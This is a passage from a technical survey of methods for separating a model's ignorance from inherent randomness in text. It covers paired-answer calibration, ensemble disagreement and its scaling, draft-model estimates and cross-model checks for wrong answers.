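In the intermediate case, seeing heads once raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.82, so V is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, as in the table.

A model is second-order calibrated if, across the inputs it treats alike, its prediction equals the average of the true distributions and its reported variances and covariances equal those of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers to the same input. Nobody has to observe the true probabilities, and standard cross-entropy training on pairs pushes the model toward second-order calibration for the same reason that such training produces ordinary calibration.

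After training, the method does not need a second answer from an outside source. It takes a response from the model and computes the response's probability, then inserts the response as the first answer and computes its probability again. The In-Context Learning Test is similar, but it relies on the model having learned from ordinary text how much weight to give a supplied answer.

### Intervals and a test for impossible answers

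If the model is calibrated on pairs, Chebyshev's inequality gives a confidence interval for the true probability. The true probability lies within √(V/β) of the model's prediction in at least a fraction 1 − β of cases. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, the margin is 0.1. For the recorded tosses, V is 0.25 and the margin with the same β is 2.2, so the interval covers everything from 0 to 1.

Johnson and colleagues also derive an interval for binary outcomes that remains valid when the model is miscalibrated. It needs a separate set of paired answers, coded as 0 or 1. For each pair, they compute:

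s = (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) / v

Here v is the variance the model predicts, kept above a minimum to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Because the two answers are independent in a given context, the numerator averages to the real squared error, (θ − q)², and s averages to the ratio of real to predicted squared error. If this ratio could be as high as 4, the method doubles the width of the intervals.

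In 2020, Barber proved that single answers can't support useful intervals of this kind without assumptions about the data. Any interval guaranteed to contain the probability at a given rate must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, that often, so it can't narrow around 0.5 for a fair coin. Barber's result doesn't apply to paired answers, because it assumes that each input occurs only once. However, paired answers require a lot of data. Johnson and colleagues used a million pairs to illustrate their intervals on a problem with a single input variable. The guarantee also holds only on average over random inputs, and may fail for those that receive a particular prediction.

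When there are many possible answers, it may be more useful to know whether an answer is possible at all. Johnson and colleagues call a response with a true probability of zero a statistical hallucination. They define the model's confidence in a response as:

C(y) = q(y) / q(y|y)

For a calibrated model, C lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that the response is a statistical hallucination is at most 1 − C. If θ now denotes the true probability of y, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives E[θ]² ≤ E[θ²] · P(θ > 0), so P(θ > 0) is at least E[θ]²/E[θ²], which equals C. A system that answers only when 1 − C is below 5% will therefore give impossible answers at most 5% of the time.

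For recorded tosses, C is 0.5 and the limit is exact because heads is impossible in half of the finals. In the intermediate case, C is 0.61, which allows a hallucination rate of up to 39%. The real rate is zero because both sides are always possible.

The definition suits answers from reliable experts better than web text. If one writer in a thousand says Vänern is in Finland, "Finland" has a small true probability, so the definition doesn't count it as a statistical hallucination.

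### Experiments with pairs

The main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. More than 50 people labelled each photograph as one of ten things, such as a truck or a deer, and the share who chose each label serves as the true distribution. Johnson and colleagues trained their networks first on 50,000 other images with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels.

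In the table, the claimed error is the model's average estimate of its squared distance from the true distribution, and the actual error is the average real distance. SNGP is a network designed to be less certain about inputs unlike its training data. The naive method assumes every image has exactly one possible label.

| Method | Claimed error | Actual error | Claimed, harder version | Actual, harder version |
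|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP's own estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Naive | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The SNGP network trained on pairs estimated its error almost exactly on both versions. It classified 94.9% of the standard images correctly, the same as the SNGP network trained without pairs. The eight networks' disagreement stayed at 0.014 while their actual error nearly tripled. To check whether overestimates and underestimates were cancelling out in the averages, the researchers also grouped images by estimated error and compared estimated with actual error within each group. The pair methods were the most accurate on this test too.

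In a second experiment, on language, the researchers trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with true statements about the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones, so the model learned some digits but not others. The table shows some of its responses about the 236th digit, which it had learned, and the 2,506th, which it hadn't. The probabilities are converted from the log-probabilities in the paper.

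| Digit | Response | Probability as first answer | Probability as second answer | Confidence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th | That is 8 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.99 |
| 2,506th | That's an even number | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th | Sure, that's six | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| 2,506th | That's spelled S E V E N | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

"That is 8" has a lower probability than "That's an even number", but only because the model can use many phrasings for a fact it has learned. Dividing q(y) by q(y|y) removes the effect of phrasing. Suppose people make a statement y with probability a whenever it is true, and the model gives a probability r that it is true. Then q(y) is r · a, q(y|y) is a, and C is r. The 0.53 for an even number is about what we would expect of a model that has learned little about the digit.

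Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by confidence left no more false statements than filtering by probability or by the number of sampled answers with the same meaning.

However, the model wasn't perfectly calibrated. C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it was enormous for a few garbled responses, such as about 4,900 for "That's spelled E two". The researchers therefore recommend rejecting responses whose C is far from 1 in either direction. This works, but it doesn't follow from the theory, and a model would be harder to calibrate on pairs of long texts than on one-line statements.

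In the third experiment, a transformer with 85 million parameters learned to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake on a small grid. One patch of ice is unsafe, and the experts always know where it is. The model's input included the location only half the time. Each training pair contained two expert routes with the same unsafe patch. When the input included the location, the filtered routes crossed the lake much as the experts' did, although the filter rejected some safe routes. When it didn't, the filter rejected every crossing and kept only the routes around the lake. An ordinary imitator would have crossed at random, since the experts usually crossed somewhere.

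### Predicting a mixture of distributions

Two answers per input reveal the variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the method to any number of answers per input. Its example is a model that reads scans of broken bones and gives a 50% chance that a cast is needed. If every such scan is ambiguous, a second doctor will disagree with the first half the time, but if each scan is clear and the model just can't read it, the doctors will always agree.

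Their models predict a mixture, a list of possible true distributions with a weight for each. The correct mixture puts all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear ones. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given mixture, the true distributions occur in exactly the proportions given by its weights.

Let p̄ be the average of the distributions in the mixture. The predictive entropy then splits into two parts:

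H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + E[D(p‖p̄)]

The second part is the Bayesian measure of disagreement, and the split works for any mixture. If the model is higher-order calibrated, the first part equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all inputs with the same prediction. The second part then equals the average divergence of those inputs' true distributions from p̄, which is the excess risk of predicting p̄ for all of them. Both results follow because calibration makes the predicted and true mixtures the same, so any average computed from one equals the average computed from the other. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data were generated.

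The guarantee applies to averages over inputs the model can't tell apart, not to single inputs. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of scans, half of which are ambiguous, while a quarter clearly need a cast and a quarter clearly don't. A higher-order calibrated model reports 0.5 bits of aleatoric and 0.5 bits of epistemic uncertainty for every scan. These averages are correct, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit for each ambiguous scan and 0 for each of the others. A language model that couldn't distinguish the sentence about Vänern from the one about Sweden's beauty would likewise report the same split for both, and only a better predictor could separate them.

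### How many answers per question

With k answers per input, a model can learn the first k moments of the mixture, meaning the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. Two answers are therefore enough to measure aleatoric uncertainty by the Brier score, which depends only on θ and θ². Entropy depends on all the moments. Consider two groups of contexts in which heads and tails are equally common overall:

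| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities of heads | 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | 0 in 32% of contexts, 1 in 32%, 0.5 in 36% |
| Two answers agree | 82% | 82% |
| Three answers agree | 73% | 73% |
| Four answers agree | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.47 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.53 bits | 0.64 bits |

Two or three answers per context aren't enough to tell these groups apart, no matter how many contexts there are. The error is modest here, and you could still easily tell both groups from the invented tosses using pairs of answers.

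Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove how much data is sufficient. By their formula, about 74,000 pairs from each group of inputs with the same prediction are enough to estimate the Brier version within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. For entropy, the sufficient number of answers per input grows as (1/error)^1.39, so an error ten times smaller takes about 24 times as many answers. The sufficient number of inputs grows exponentially in (1/error)^1.39.

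Those figures are for questions with two possible answers. For larger sets of answers, the paper shows that a model calibrated on k answers per question is within (number of possible answers)/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, measured as a distance that can't exceed 2. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so for next-token prediction the bound is uninformative until we have more than 64 million continuations of each context. Far fewer might be enough in practice, since most contexts have only a handful of likely continuations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

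Their experiments calibrated an existing model in a simple way. They sorted images into 100 groups by the model's top class and its confidence, collected k labels for each image in a calibration set, and used the collection of label frequencies in each group as the predicted mixture for every image in that group. The table shows the average error in estimated aleatoric uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. The last column is for networks trained directly on groups of labels.

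| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ | FER+, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | – |
| 50 | 0.026 | – | – |

Much of the improvement occurs because entropy estimated from a few labels is usually too low. A single label always gives zero entropy. For an image with two equally likely labels, the true entropy is 1 bit, but two labels give an average of only 0.5 bits because they agree half the time. Ten labels give about 0.92 bits. The measured error at 10 labels on FER+ or 50 on CIFAR-10H is also too low, because the "true" distribution comes from about the same number of labels and has nearly the same bias.

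The size of the CIFAR-10H errors is also puzzling. The paper gives the average true entropy as 0.17. If the errors are averages over images in the same units, a method that always estimated zero would have an error of 0.17, well below the 0.307 for two labels. The trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

The model's estimates did pick out sensible examples. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly of objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people identified easily. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

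*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to estimate and correct second-order calibration error for models that report a mean and a variance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses the similar term "epistemic calibration" for a weaker requirement, that whenever a model predicts a certain distribution over probabilities, the outcome occurs at the rate given by that distribution's mean. One outcome per input is enough to check this requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that the distribution's spread is correct. A model that attributed all its uncertainty to ignorance would meet it on both the recorded and the invented tosses.

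### Where a language model could get second answers

Long contexts almost never recur in ordinary text, so researchers who want pairs of answers have to collect or simulate them. Each method requires an assumption about where the answers come from.

People could write paired answers. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for fine-tuning, which needs far less data than pre-training. The answers in a pair must be independent, though. If two journalists adapt the same agency report, their articles will share its choices of wording as well as its facts, and the method will wrongly count those choices as knowledge that the model lacks.

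The result also depends on what the two writers have in common. If two strangers continue "My birthday is in __", they will usually name different months, and the model's uncertainty will count as aleatoric. If the same person answers twice, the months will match, and the same uncertainty will count as epistemic. The frozen lake experiment resembled the second case, since both experts knew about the same unsafe patch. When people collect pairs, their choice of who answers therefore determines what the model could have known.

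A larger model could supply the answers instead. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that someone training a small model to imitate a large one can sample as many answers from it as they like. This assumes, as the labels from paired models do, that the large model's distribution is the true one. But it needs only the large model's text, so it would work with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

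The easiest source of repeated answers is the model under study. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes sampling ten answers to each question from a base model and using the variation in their meaning to train the model to word its answers more or less confidently. The method treats this variation as a stand-in for the model's true uncertainty, which is reasonable if only total uncertainty matters. But sampled answers can't replace pairs of answers from the world. Two independent samples from the model are both y with probability q(y)², so their covariance is zero whatever the model has learned. A model that doesn't know the result of a recorded coin toss will produce samples that disagree half the time, just as it would for an invented toss.

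## Disagreement among models: how much ignorance it reveals and whether it flags errors

Separately trained models may disagree about something they have failed to learn, which sampling one model twice can't reveal. Suppose ten models are trained on the same text, and five complete "Vänern is the largest lake in __" with "Sweden" and five with "Norway". Their training evidently didn't settle the question, and at least five of them haven't learned the answer.

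Agreement is harder to interpret, because a group of models, called an ensemble, can agree and be wrong. Models of one size trained on the same text often differ only in their seed, the number that sets their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They disagree where training left the answer to chance. But if the text never mentions a fact, or an answer requires a calculation too long for any model of that size, all of them will probably make the same guess. An error that many web pages repeat will also appear in every model.

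### Visible and invisible ignorance

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues turn this into an exact split of the excess loss. They first combine the predictions q₁ to q_S of S models into one, by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each token t:

pool(t) = [q₁(t) · q₂(t) · … · q_S(t)]^(1/S) / Z

Z is the sum of the geometric means over all tokens, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the pool's loss if the next token is t:

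−log₂ pool(t) = average of the models' losses on t + log₂ Z

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so Z is at most 1 and −log₂ Z is never negative. The pooled prediction's loss is therefore lower than the models' average loss by −log₂ Z, whichever token comes next. This difference, averaged over contexts, is the ensemble spread. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, and we can calculate it without knowing the true distribution.

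Subtracting the irreducible loss E from the models' average loss then gives:

average loss − E = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

average excess loss = spread + excess loss of the pooled prediction

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread among the models the visible part of their epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the ignorance that remains after the models' differences cancel out.

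The table shows three invented cases with two models each. In the first two cases, one model gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so the pool gives it 0.5. All values except those in the last column are in bits.

| Context | Predictions for heads | Average loss | Irreducible part | Spread (visible) | Invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded toss that came up heads | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 24% |
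| Invented toss | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0 | 100% |
| Recorded toss that came up heads | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The spread is the same in the first two rows because the predictions are the same. It accounts for all of the models' ignorance in the invented toss but only a quarter of it in the recorded toss. The spread alone therefore gives a researcher a lower limit on the average excess loss, but not how far above that limit the loss is.

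### How much of the excess loss is visible

To estimate the visible share, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread within each of 72 groups of public models, on the same recent web passages they used to estimate the loss floor. In 28 groups, all from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, the models differed only in their seeds. In the rest, they also differed in other ways, such as their training data or recipe. Most of the Qwen groups, for instance, paired a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size. A small group understates the disagreement a large one would show, so the researchers multiplied the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models in the group, which doubles it for a pair.

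The table combines their measurements with three values for the floor: their best estimate of 0.317 nats per byte and the two ends of the plausible range. The losses are also in nats per byte.

| Model | Average loss | Corrected spread | Visible share, floor 0.260 | Visible share, floor 0.317 | Visible share, floor 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0.047 | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
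| Pythia, 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 9.1% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 7.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 8.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% |

Disagreement thus accounts for only about a tenth of these models' excess loss. An estimate of their ignorance based on disagreement alone would be too low by a factor of seven to fourteen.

The visible share grows with model size because the invisible part falls faster than the spread. The spread falls with the number of parameters N as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. The invisible part also falls roughly as a power of N, with an exponent between 0.17 and 0.33. Doubling a model's size therefore removes 5% to 13% of the spread and 11% to 20% of the invisible part. If both trends continued to a trillion parameters, most of the excess loss would still be invisible, since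 the visible share would be 13% for the character-level models, 33% for the Qwen pairs, and in between for the other families.

The spread measurements don't depend on the floor, but the visible share does. If the floor were zero, the share would fall with model size in all four public families. The trend changes direction at a floor between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte, well below the plausible range, so the share probably grows with size. How fast it grows is much less certain. Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, it rises by about one percentage point with the lowest plausible floor and by five with the highest. The floor estimate also comes from the same models and relies on the same kind of power laws, so it isn't an independent check.

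The separate power laws for the visible and invisible parts of the excess loss can't both be exact if the total follows a power law too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses both ways, with one law for the total and with a law for each part, and the two fits predicted the losses of held-out models about equally well. But with a law for the total, the visible share would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible. The researchers can't tell from their measurements which description fails, because the two differ clearly only at sizes larger than any they tested.

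### What changes the spread

If disagreement came only from a shortage of data, more data should reduce it. Under standard conditions in Bayesian statistics, the variance among plausible parameter settings shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of independent observations. Neural networks violate some of those conditions, partly because many different settings of their weights compute the same function. In the character-level models, the spread changed little once training had passed about 25 bytes per parameter. In three pairs of Qwen models, disagreement fell sharply when the context grew from one token to a few, but it hardly changed between 16 tokens and 32,768.

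Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy of predictions from a separate model, OLMo-7B, and measured how much Pythia models disagreed in each group. Disagreement fell quickly with model size on low-entropy tokens and slowly on high-entropy ones, so the high-entropy tokens made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. This may explain why the total falls so slowly. The high-entropy tokens may include free choices of words as well as obscure facts, since models can disagree about the exact probabilities in either case.

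The models also disagreed more on unfamiliar kinds of text. On chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs, the spread could be several times higher than on web pages. We would expect this of a measure of ignorance, although some of these texts may have been in the training data.

### Does less disagreement mean less ignorance?

Others had already found that disagreement shrinks as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse and shows how it can occur without any gain in knowledge. Suppose two models give heads a probability of 0.9 and two others give it 0.1. As four separate models, they have a Bayesian disagreement of 0.53 bits. If they are grouped into two pairs, each with one model of each kind, and the probabilities are averaged within each pair, both pairs predict 0.5 and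 their disagreement is zero. For a recorded toss, each pair still has an excess loss of 1 bit.

The total disagreement among all the models equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their average predictions approach the same limit, so all the disagreement ends up within the groups, and comparing the groups' pooled predictions misses it.

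Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. He arranged them in groups of increasing size and showed them photographs of house numbers, which they had not been trained to recognise. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about the house numbers, and their disagreement was slightly less reliable for telling these unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

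Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like such a group, because its layers average over many internal units. To support this, he trained simple networks of different widths on handwritten digits. The wider networks disagreed less, though they were no more accurate, and their disagreement was slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. So disagreement can collapse and still be useful for ranking inputs. Kirsch notes that the results in wide networks may have other explanations. All of this evidence comes from small regression problems and image classifiers.

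Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso et al., 2025) also found power laws for uncertainty in vision models, but that uncertainty depended only weakly on data when language models were fine-tuned. They argue that these laws describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and don't show how the total changes with scale.

On this view, the decline in disagreement among language models doesn't mean ensembles are becoming less informative, because the ignorance that disagreement misses is falling faster. Kirsch's digit networks might be an exception, since they disagreed less without becoming more accurate. But accuracy isn't the same as loss, so we can't use it to calculate what share of their ignorance their disagreement revealed. For any kind of model, it would be a mistake to treat the ratio of a small ensemble's disagreement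 to a large one's as the ratio of their ignorance.

### Predicting where a model is ignorant

Even if disagreement reveals only a tenth of the ignorance, it could still show where the ignorance is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in the same experiment as their probes, using the spread in each context to predict the average KL divergence from a stronger reference model to the ensemble's members. The table compares the spread with a single member's entropy for the largest models tested in each family.

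| Models | R² of entropy | R² of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million parameters, three models | 0.265 | 0.351 |
| DataDecide, 598 million, three models | 0.127 | 0.273 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, two models | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion, three models | 0.116 | 0.347 |

The spread was a better predictor than entropy in every public family at these sizes, by the widest margin for Qwen. Entropy was better at every size in the character-level models, which have at most about 51 million parameters in this test. This fits the finding that the visible share is smallest in small models.

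However, the spread has a built-in advantage. The same algebra that splits the excess loss also splits the quantity it is predicting, where r is the reference model's prediction:

average D(r‖member) = spread + D(r‖pool)

So the spread (before the correction for ensemble size) is one of the two parts of the target, and it would predict the target to some extent even if it were unrelated to the other part. That success is legitimate if the reference is right, because the spread is then part of the excess loss. But a researcher who wants to know whether disagreement also signals the ignorance that the models share would need to use it to predict only the other part, D(r‖pool).

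### Cheaper ensembles disagree less

Training several language models from scratch is expensive, so researchers often train one model most of the way and then let copies of it continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of this shortcut in their character-level models, comparing pairs that shared part of their training with pairs that shared none. If f is the shared fraction of the training, then:

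share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 · f^0.445

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the spread, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%. The formula describes only the measured range. It can't hold when f is 1, because two identical models have no spread.

Freezing the shared model and training only adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, takes even less compute. Pairs of adapters added after 62.5% of the training had 9% to 18% of the spread of independent models, compared with 25% to 38% for pairs in which all the weights kept training. The adapters also used different optimiser settings, so the freezing may not account for the whole difference. Both results come from models with at most 170 million parameters and a single pair in each setting.

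Rewarding the models for disagreeing barely improved their pooled prediction and in one case made it worse. The reward raised the spread of late-branching pairs to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its usual value, but the models' individual losses also rose, cancelling 93% to 106% of the added spread. Most of the new disagreement was about errors that the reward had caused.

These results are a reason for caution about any method that creates an ensemble by making small changes to one trained model. The copies share almost all of the original's gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that the original has learned the answer.

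### Small models as stand-ins for a large one

The paired-model experiments use a large model to estimate a small model's ignorance. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using several small models to estimate a large model's uncertainty. The small models are draft models, which developers already use to speed up text generation. A draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model, called the target, then checks them all in a single run.

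The starting point is the Bayesian definition, in which the target's epistemic uncertainty is the average divergence of plausible versions of the target from their combined prediction p̄. Running many versions of a large model is too expensive, so Park and colleagues replace them with drafts q₁ to q_K. If q̄ is the drafts' average prediction, then:

average D(q_k‖p̄) = average D(q_k‖q̄) + D(q̄‖p̄)

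The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the divergence from the drafts to the target. This equation is exact, but the step before it assumes that small models are plausible versions of the large one.

That assumption can fail badly when the target predicts better than the drafts. Suppose every draft gives Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2 for the lake sentence, while the target gives Sweden 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The drafts agree with each other, but their divergence from the target is 2.48 bits. The method would count all of this as the target's ignorance, although the target's actual excess loss is 0.03 bits. The paired-model method would more naturally count the same gap as the small models' ignorance. Park and colleagues prove that a related estimate, with the divergence taken in the other direction, is too high unless the drafts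 match the target's combined prediction exactly.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and six draft models of either 3 billion or 1 billion parameters. All the data came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The target wrote four solutions to each problem, and the drafts trained on these solutions. In the best version, the drafts trained on separate parts of the data, which kept them from becoming too similar. Another small model, trained to imitate the average of many noisy copies of the target, supplied p̄.

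No direct measurement of the target's uncertainty exists to compare with the estimates, so Park and colleagues made three copies of the target, added random noise to their weights, and treated the disagreement among the copies as the true value. The table shows the estimates' typical error, their rank correlation with this value, and their AUC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. TokUR, an earlier method, runs the noisy 8-billion-parameter model three times.

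| Method | Error (RMSE) | Rank correlation | AUC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B drafts without training | 0.327 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
| 3B drafts, trained on separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 | 0.784 |
| 1B drafts without training | 0.572 | 0.819 | – |
| 1B drafts, trained on separate data | 0.444 | 0.895 | 0.778 |
| TokUR | – | – | 0.782 |

Training the 3B drafts reduced the error in their estimate of the supposed true uncertainty by 37.7%, but they were no better at detecting wrong answers. One reason may be that the supposed true value is itself a poor measure of ignorance. Noisy copies of a single model are an extreme case of a low-compute ensemble, and if the original is confidently wrong, small changes to its weights will seldom correct it.

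The high rank correlations are also weak evidence, because on many tokens in a mathematical solution every model puts nearly all its probability on the same next symbol. Nearly any measure of disagreement will be close to zero on those tokens and larger elsewhere. Even drafts with no special training had a correlation of 0.88. A harder test would compare the estimates among tokens where the target's entropy is similar.

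The method saves computation only if the drafts are small enough. TokUR runs an 8B model three times per token, for a total of 24 billion parameters. Six 1B drafts and one run of the 8B target total 14 billion, or 42% less, but six 3B drafts and the target total 26 billion. The extra computation is negligible only for someone who already runs all the drafts to speed up generation.

### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

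A chatbot user may care more about whether an answer is wrong than about the exact excess loss. A popular check is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if it keeps changing. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also comparing the answer with other models' answers.

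Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. It uses a similarity score that is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and lower when they differ:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between two answers from the model under study.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between one of its answers and an answer from another model.
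- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

Here, "aleatoric" refers to the variation in a model's own answers, which is close to predictive entropy and can come from ignorance. In the rest of this subject, it refers to the entropy of text, which doesn't depend on the model. The table applies the three definitions to invented cases, counting two answers as similar (1) only if they are the same word.

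| Question | Model under study | Other models | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of Vänern | Sweden 0.4, Norway 0.4, Europe 0.2 | Always Sweden | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Something beautiful in Sweden | Landscapes 0.4, cities 0.4, lakes 0.2 | The same | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Country of Vänern | Always Norway | Always Sweden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Country of Vänern | Always Norway | Always Norway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

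In the first row, the model's uncertainty comes entirely from ignorance, but the method labels all of it aleatoric, even though the other models get the answer right. The harmless choice of words in the second row gets nearly the same scores. The method works as intended in the third row, where the model is consistently wrong and the others give different answers. In the last row, all the models make the same error and every score is zero.

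Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The ten tasks included trivia, questions about documents, school mathematics, German-to-English translation and news summaries. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers allowed each score ten answers per question, either ten from the model under study or two from each of the five models.

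Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own variation did on every task. The AUC rose most on HotpotQA (by 0.15), whose questions require combining several facts, on CoQA's conversational questions (by 0.14) and on translation (by 0.13). For Mistral, total uncertainty had an average AUC of 0.72 over the tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, comparison with another model raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

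The extra information was most useful when the model's own answers varied little, as the method's motivation predicts. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of cases in which those answers varied least. Among these, wrong answers had significantly higher "epistemic" scores than right ones. The difference shrank as the model's answers became more variable. A system that queries other models only when the first model's answers vary a lot would therefore miss the cases in which the other models' answers help most.

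The models' overconfidence may contribute to this success. All five models were instruction-tuned, which often damages calibration, so part of what the other models detect could be confidence that the tuning added. Detecting it would still help someone checking answers, but it would correct miscalibration rather than reveal missing knowledge.

The "epistemic" score alone predicted errors poorly. The researchers ranked the answers by each score, discarded the least trusted ones at every possible cutoff, and averaged the error rate of the rest. By this measure, the "epistemic" score did worse than the model's own variation on seven of the ten tasks, while the total score did best on all ten. The total score's advantage over the model's own variation was sometimes modest in practice. After the least trusted fifth of the answers was discarded, 69.2% of the remaining HotpotQA answers were correct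 with the total score and 66.2% with the model's own variation. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%.

The score also did better on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72 across the datasets). When a question has one right answer, models that know it agree, and those that don't usually make different mistakes. But two models can write different news summaries that are both good, so disagreement there is a much weaker sign of error. Disagreement between models can therefore confuse ignorance with free choice, as the entropy of a single model does.

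A high AUC for detecting wrong answers doesn't show that a method has correctly separated the model's ignorance from the unpredictability of text. Detecting errors only requires a score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the sum of two mislabelled parts can meet that requirement. To test the labels, researchers would need questions on which the model's answers vary for known reasons, such as matched questions, some with one right answer and some with several.

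### Is it the other model's size or its difference?

A larger model might work well as a reference for a smaller one because it knows more or because it makes different errors. Hamidieh and colleagues studied Mistral 7B by comparing it with one other model at a time, from 0.43 times Mistral's size upward. Total uncertainty had a higher AUC than Mistral's own variation even when the other model was smaller or about the same size. In another experiment, comparing models with smaller, less accurate ones still improved the AUC for the larger models.

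For detecting wrong answers, then, the other model doesn't have to be larger, as long as it makes different mistakes. But on TriviaQA the gain was greater with larger and more capable models, which suggests that knowledge helps too. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because models of different sizes can also differ in training data and training quality. Varying only size, within a family trained on the same text, would give a clearer answer.

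The Pythia models allow such a comparison for excess loss on ordinary text, because all trained on 300 billion tokens. The measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues include ten Pythia models with 70 million parameters each. Their average loss is 0.755 nats per byte, and pooling all ten lowers it to 0.717. A typical Pythia model with 405 million parameters has a loss of 0.588. Comparison with the larger model thus reveals more than four times as much avoidable loss as disagreement among the ten small ones, although the larger model has little more than half their combined parameters.

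A larger model doesn't always do better than a pair of smaller ones. In one comparison, two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.559, lower than the 0.565 of a single model with 759 million parameters and the same amount of training data. However, the single model was earlier in its training schedule, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data with about the same total compute as the pair, had almost the same loss as the pair.

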